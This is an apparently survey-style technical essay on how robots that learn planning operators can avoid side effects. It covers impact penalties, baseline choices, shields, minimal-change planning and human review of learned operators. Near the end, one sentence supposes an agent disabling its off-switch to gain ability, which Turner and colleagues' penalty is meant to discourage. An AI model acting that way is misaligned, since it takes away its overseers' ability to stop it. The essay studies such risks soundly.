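The detector provides the fluents before and after an executor runs, so a program can compare them and flag every change that the operator does not list. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* suggests this kind of monitoring, which would track both side effects and whether the goal is still achievable. It would not prevent the robot from breaking a vase the first time, but the program could then correct the operator, and the planner could try to avoid breaking another.

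Some operator-learning systems already do part of this. HyGOAL takes an operator's effects from observed changes, and SPOTTER treats every unlisted fluent as unknown. A program could combine the two by running the finished executor from many starting states and sorting the fluents into three groups:

- Fluents that always end with the same value, and sometimes change, become effects.
- Fluents that never change become static.
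- All the others become unknown.

For the behaviour that moves the ball, locked(door) would be static. If the agent breaks the vase from some starting states but not others, intact(vase) would be unknown. The planner could then plan further ahead than it can with SPOTTER's operators, without assuming the vase is intact. Sarathy and colleagues leave learned operators with static fluents to future work, so this is untested.

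Detecting rare side effects takes many trial runs. If a behaviour breaks the vase once in 100 runs on average, there is a 37% chance of seeing no breakage in 100 runs and a 5% chance of seeing none in 300. Most of the practice runs do not count towards this total, because the policy was still changing.

### The case for leaving effects out

Recording every change can make planning much harder. In *Learning Efficient Abstract Planning Models that Choose What to Predict*, Kumar, McClinton and colleagues (2022) argue that an operator should list only the changes a planner needs. In their example, a robot drives up to a book and happens to stop within reach of another book, two board games and a video game. If each of these four objects may or may not be within reach, the same movement has 16 possible outcomes, and a program that records every change may need an operator for each.

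Their method learns from demonstrations. Like SPOTTER, it uses regression, working backwards from the goal to find which facts the rest of the plan needs. When a step makes several facts true, the new operator lists only the needed ones. The method starts with no operators, adds one whenever the existing ones cannot explain part of a demonstration, and deletes any that prove unnecessary.

The method treats facts that become false more cautiously, because an operator may not predict anything that a demonstration contradicts. For example, after the robot drives to a book, the planner stops relying on any other object being within reach, even though some are. If a demonstration included a broken vase, the same rule would stop the planner from relying on intact(vase), probably for every vase in the building. But if the engineer had used the predicate broken(vase) instead, the operator would contain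 no warning, because the breakage would be a new fact that no later step needed.

Kumar and colleagues compared their method with one that creates a separate operator for every distinct set of changes. The test tasks had more objects than the demonstrations.

| Environment | Success with necessary changes only | Success with every change | Operators with necessary changes only | Operators with every change |
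|---|---|---|---|---|
| Painting | 99% | 99% | 10 | 11 |
| Cluttered Painting | 99% | 0% | 13 | 25 |
| Collecting Cans | 77% | 0% | 6 | 53 |
| Sorting Books | 69% | 0% | 15 | 76 |

Cluttered Painting is the same task as Painting, except that the robot can be next to many objects at once. Irrelevant changes therefore seem to account for the drop from 99% to 0%.

*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* recommends the opposite, learning more of an action's effects than a particular task needs, because safety methods will otherwise be inadequate. The results of Kumar and colleagues are strong evidence against searching with a full record of changes, but they do not rule out searching with short operators and then checking the finished plan, which may have only five steps, against the full record. Neither paper tests this approach. Kumar and colleagues also used hand-written controllers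 rather than behaviours learned after a planning failure.

### Penalising lost options

A better description does not make the behaviour safer, but the designer can change the reward to get the agent to walk around the vase. Lu and colleagues' system does this in a limited way, since it counts an effect as achieved only if no other objects have changed unintentionally. Researchers have also developed more general penalties that do not require a list of things to protect.

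Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making states harder to reach. The penalty compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, and R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can reach x at all and 0 if it cannot. At each step, the program subtracts β × d from the reward, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

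Suppose the vase is intact in half of all states and the agent can reach every state before breaking it. Breaking the vase puts half the states permanently out of reach, so d = 0.5. Moving the ball carries no penalty in the simplest version, because the agent can put it back.

An alternative method penalises the agent only for being unable to return to the baseline state. Any irreversible change then incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent is penalised no more for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each vase broken, but by less each time. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first makes half of all states unreachable, breaking the second a further quarter, and breaking the tenth only about a thousandth. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help.

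One of their tests resembles the blocked door. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The agent took the longer route with relative reachability, but pushed the box into the corner with the simpler penalty or no penalty.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, instead penalise changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals. Their adjusted reward is

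R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where Qᵢ(s, a) is the value of action a for the i-th of several auxiliary reward functions, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary functions can be random. In a test where the agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, five random functions were enough.

This penalty would be easier to add to SPOTTER than relative reachability, because SPOTTER already trains several Q-learners on the same experience. Relative reachability, in its exact form, needs a value for every pair of states, which is about 3.9 billion pairs for a room with 62,500 layouts.

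### What should the agent's effects be compared with?

Both penalties need a baseline, and a poor choice can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- *The starting state.* The agent has a reason to prevent changes that it did not cause. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.
- *The state if the agent had never acted.* The agent has a reason to undo its own useful work. It earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back because the vase would have broken without its help.
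- *The state if the agent had done nothing on its latest step.* This avoids both problems, but the program must also predict later events to catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

The last baseline would suit SPOTTER's room, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, so the baseline is the previous state. It works less well where doing nothing is dangerous. If the agent is driving on a winding road and doing nothing would crash the car, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

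### How large must the penalty be?

In the vase example, the six-action route through the vase is worth about 0.037 more than the ten-action route around it, so any larger penalty makes the learner go around.

Relative reachability gives breaking the vase a penalty of 0.5β. For the agent to prefer the safe route, β has to be a little above 0.075. With Turner and colleagues' default λ of 0.67, the breakage has to change the total auxiliary value by about 6%. The change may need to be larger in practice, because ordinary movement can also affect the auxiliary values and the safe route has four more steps.

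Even a small penalty for moving the ball could also lead SPOTTER to reject the operator, because the safe route's value is only 0.014 above the threshold of 0.9. Estimating the probability of success separately, as Bagaria and colleagues do, would avoid this. The penalty would then affect which route the agent learns but not whether the route counts as reliable.

Neither penalty protects the vase during training. Turner and colleagues had their agent explore at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 episodes. Krakovna and colleagues had theirs begin with entirely random actions and reduced the randomness to zero over 9,000 episodes. An agent that starts without a model of breakage will generally have to break a vase to learn the penalty for breaking one. Both groups tested their methods in small grid worlds, without planning operators.

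### Choosing plans with fewer side effects

These penalties measure the agent's own abilities, which may not match what other people or robots need. For example, a tall robot can still reach a tool it has put on a high shelf, but a shorter robot cannot. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, gives this example and describes a planner that can take other agents into account.

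Their simplest method looks for a plan that changes as few fluents as possible. Once a plan has reached the goal, the planner must add a bookkeeping action for every fluent that the goal does not mention. This action costs 0 if the fluent has kept its original value and 1 if the value has changed. The plan with the lowest total cost therefore has the fewest side effects.

Another version counts the goals that other agents can no longer achieve. In one test, a truck leaks oil on its way to a factory, and animals cannot cross the oil. The direct route blocks all three of the animals' possible goals. Minimising changed fluents reduced the changes from 17 to 13 but still left all three goals blocked, because it treated every change as equally bad. When the planner minimised blocked goals instead, it cleaned up some of the oil and left only one blocked.

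This kind of planning takes longer than ordinary planning, which took half a second in the truck problem, compared with 38 seconds when minimising blocked goals. In a storage problem, adding irrelevant duplicates that tripled the number of objects increased the time needed to minimise changed fluents from 7 to 164 seconds, not counting preparation. A system that learns a large vocabulary to represent more side effects could therefore become slow at planning.

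Klassen and colleagues used hand-written domains that specified every effect of each action. Learned operators may be wrong or incomplete. If an operator wrongly specifies that the vase stays intact, breaking it adds no penalty to the plan. If the operator leaves the vase's state unknown, as in SPOTTER, neither bookkeeping action applies and the planner finds no plan.

A designer could add another bookkeeping action for unknown fluents, but would have to choose its cost carefully. SPOTTER's published operator leaves 139 fluents unknown. If each cost 1, the operator would seem far worse than one known to break ten vases. A better cost might be the observed frequency of each change. If the vase broke in five of 100 trial runs, leaving its state unknown would cost 0.05. The total would then estimate how many fluents the plan is likely to change. This again requires recording what the behaviour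 does.

The planner also cannot change the route an executor takes. If the only operator for clearing the doorway breaks the vase, even the best plan will break it. A strict requirement to keep the vase intact would instead cause an impasse, and the agent could then learn a safer behaviour.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies a strict requirement of this kind, a condition that must remain false throughout a plan. Unlike a goal, which applies only to the final state, it could rule out a plan that opens a garden gate and closes it before the end. But the planner represents only the states between operators, so it will miss the open gate if a single learned executor both opens and closes it.

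### Restricting what the agent can try

To protect the vase during training, the designer has to stop the agent from taking certain actions. A common method is a *shield*, which gives the agent a set of allowed actions in each state. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a mechanism that changes the agent's choice only when it is not allowed. Its implementation uses Q-learning and replaces a forbidden action with the allowed action that has the highest value.

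In the vase example, the shield could forbid "move forward" whenever the vase is directly ahead. The agent could not break the vase during training, so it would have to learn the ten-action route. The designer should leave the shield on after training, because a neural network might give a high value to an action the agent has never tried. This is less of a risk with a table of values that starts at zero, because a forbidden action keeps its value of zero and the executor is unlikely to choose it.

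Shields require some knowledge of the environment, which an agent that is exploring because its model is incomplete may lack. However, a shield for the vase only requires predicting which actions would break it, not knowing how to clear a doorway.

Recent work could make shields easier to try in these systems. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Tempest, a tool for creating shields, and provides models for MiniGrid, the platform on which Sarathy and colleagues tested SPOTTER. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) applies shields to options, the form that executors take. The designer writes logical rules that give an action's probability of being safe, based on what the agent senses in the four neighbouring cells. In the test map, some rules depend on whether it is school time, and the best safe route requires a long detour.

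A shield can also learn from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* updates its shield as new data arrive. To gather enough data, the agent must sometimes take actions the shield does not allow, which trades safety for exploration. For example, if nobody has told the program that vases break, the agent may have to break one before the shield can stop it from breaking others.

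None of the operator-learning systems described earlier uses this kind of shield. One would fit naturally into Li and colleagues' system, because its bridge policy already chooses from an explicit list of actions that a designer could restrict.

### Asking a person before adding an operator

A person could also review each learned operator before the planner uses it. This comes too late to prevent damage during training, but it could keep a harmful behaviour out of later plans.

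The reviewer would need to see the behaviour as well as the operator, because the operator's description may omit the damage. The names of learned predicates may also mislead, since a predicate called IsOpen may not match what the network has learned to recognise. A useful report might include recordings of the executor running from different starting states and a list of everything that changed.

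A few recordings would not be enough. If the agent breaks the vase from five of 100 starting states, there is a 77% chance that recordings from five randomly chosen states will not show it breaking the vase. Choosing starting states near fragile objects would help.

At one minute each, a person would need about 151 hours to review the 9,049 operators from SPOTTER's long experiment. But the operators all shared one policy, so the person could review the behaviour once and leave the program to check the different starting conditions.

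*An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* describes two related ways of involving people. In a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, the program asks the user which features of the environment are safe to change. In another, by Nguyen and colleagues, the planner offers several different plans and the user picks one. A user who knows that one route crosses a newly polished floor could avoid that route even if the planner doesn't represent the polish. Both methods take up people's time, and neither deals with approving learned operators.

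### Changes that no predicate can express

If the planner has no fluent for scratches, it cannot list them as effects, mark them as unknown or minimise them. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on a representation detailed enough to record, for example, whether a vase is broken.

Penalties and shields can work with raw states, so they do not need a predicate for every kind of damage. Suppose a simulator represents scratches on the floor and the agent cannot remove them. Relative reachability would penalise the agent for scratching the floor by dragging a box, even if the planner had no predicate for scratches, and the learner could discover that lifting the box is better. A hand-written shield could forbid dragging, but only if its designer had thought of the problem.

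If the simulator leaves out scratches too, practicing in it won't reveal them. Someone would have to notice them on the real floor. A program could compare camera images or record every low-level variable that changes, as Konidaris and colleagues' masks do, but it would also pick up harmless changes such as the robot's new position. A person would still have to decide which changes matter.

### When recovery requires an excluded change

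A shield should be based on a separate set of safety rules rather than on the hand-written operators, which have just proved inadequate. If it forbade every change that those operators don't list, SPOTTER's agent could never clear the doorway.

Penalties are more flexible. Krakovna and colleagues contrast breaking a vase to save time with breaking eggs, which is necessary to make an omelette. They set the penalty high enough to outweigh the time saved, but lower than the reward for making the omelette.

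In the vase example, the same reasoning gives a range for β of about 0.075 to 1.9. If β is just above 0.075, the agent goes around the vase when it can. If the vase blocks the only path and the agent cannot move it, breaking it is still worthwhile as long as 0.5β is below about 0.95. This assumes that SPOTTER tests reliability separately, since its usual threshold would reject the penalised behaviour.

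Turner and colleagues' penalty could discourage even a harmless recovery, because it applies to gains in ability as well as losses. Clearing the doorway lets the agent reach the next room, which may make it better able to achieve many auxiliary goals. They penalise gains because an agent that disables its off-switch also becomes more able to pursue other goals, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can discourage desirable changes.

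No setting of β can determine whether opening the door is worth breaking a vase, because SPOTTER gives the learner a reward of 1 whether the agent is fetching a snack or reaching a trapped person. If every recovery causes damage, the agent could stop and ask, as in Zhang, Durfee and Singh's method, but only if it discovered the damage in a simulator rather than by breaking the vase.
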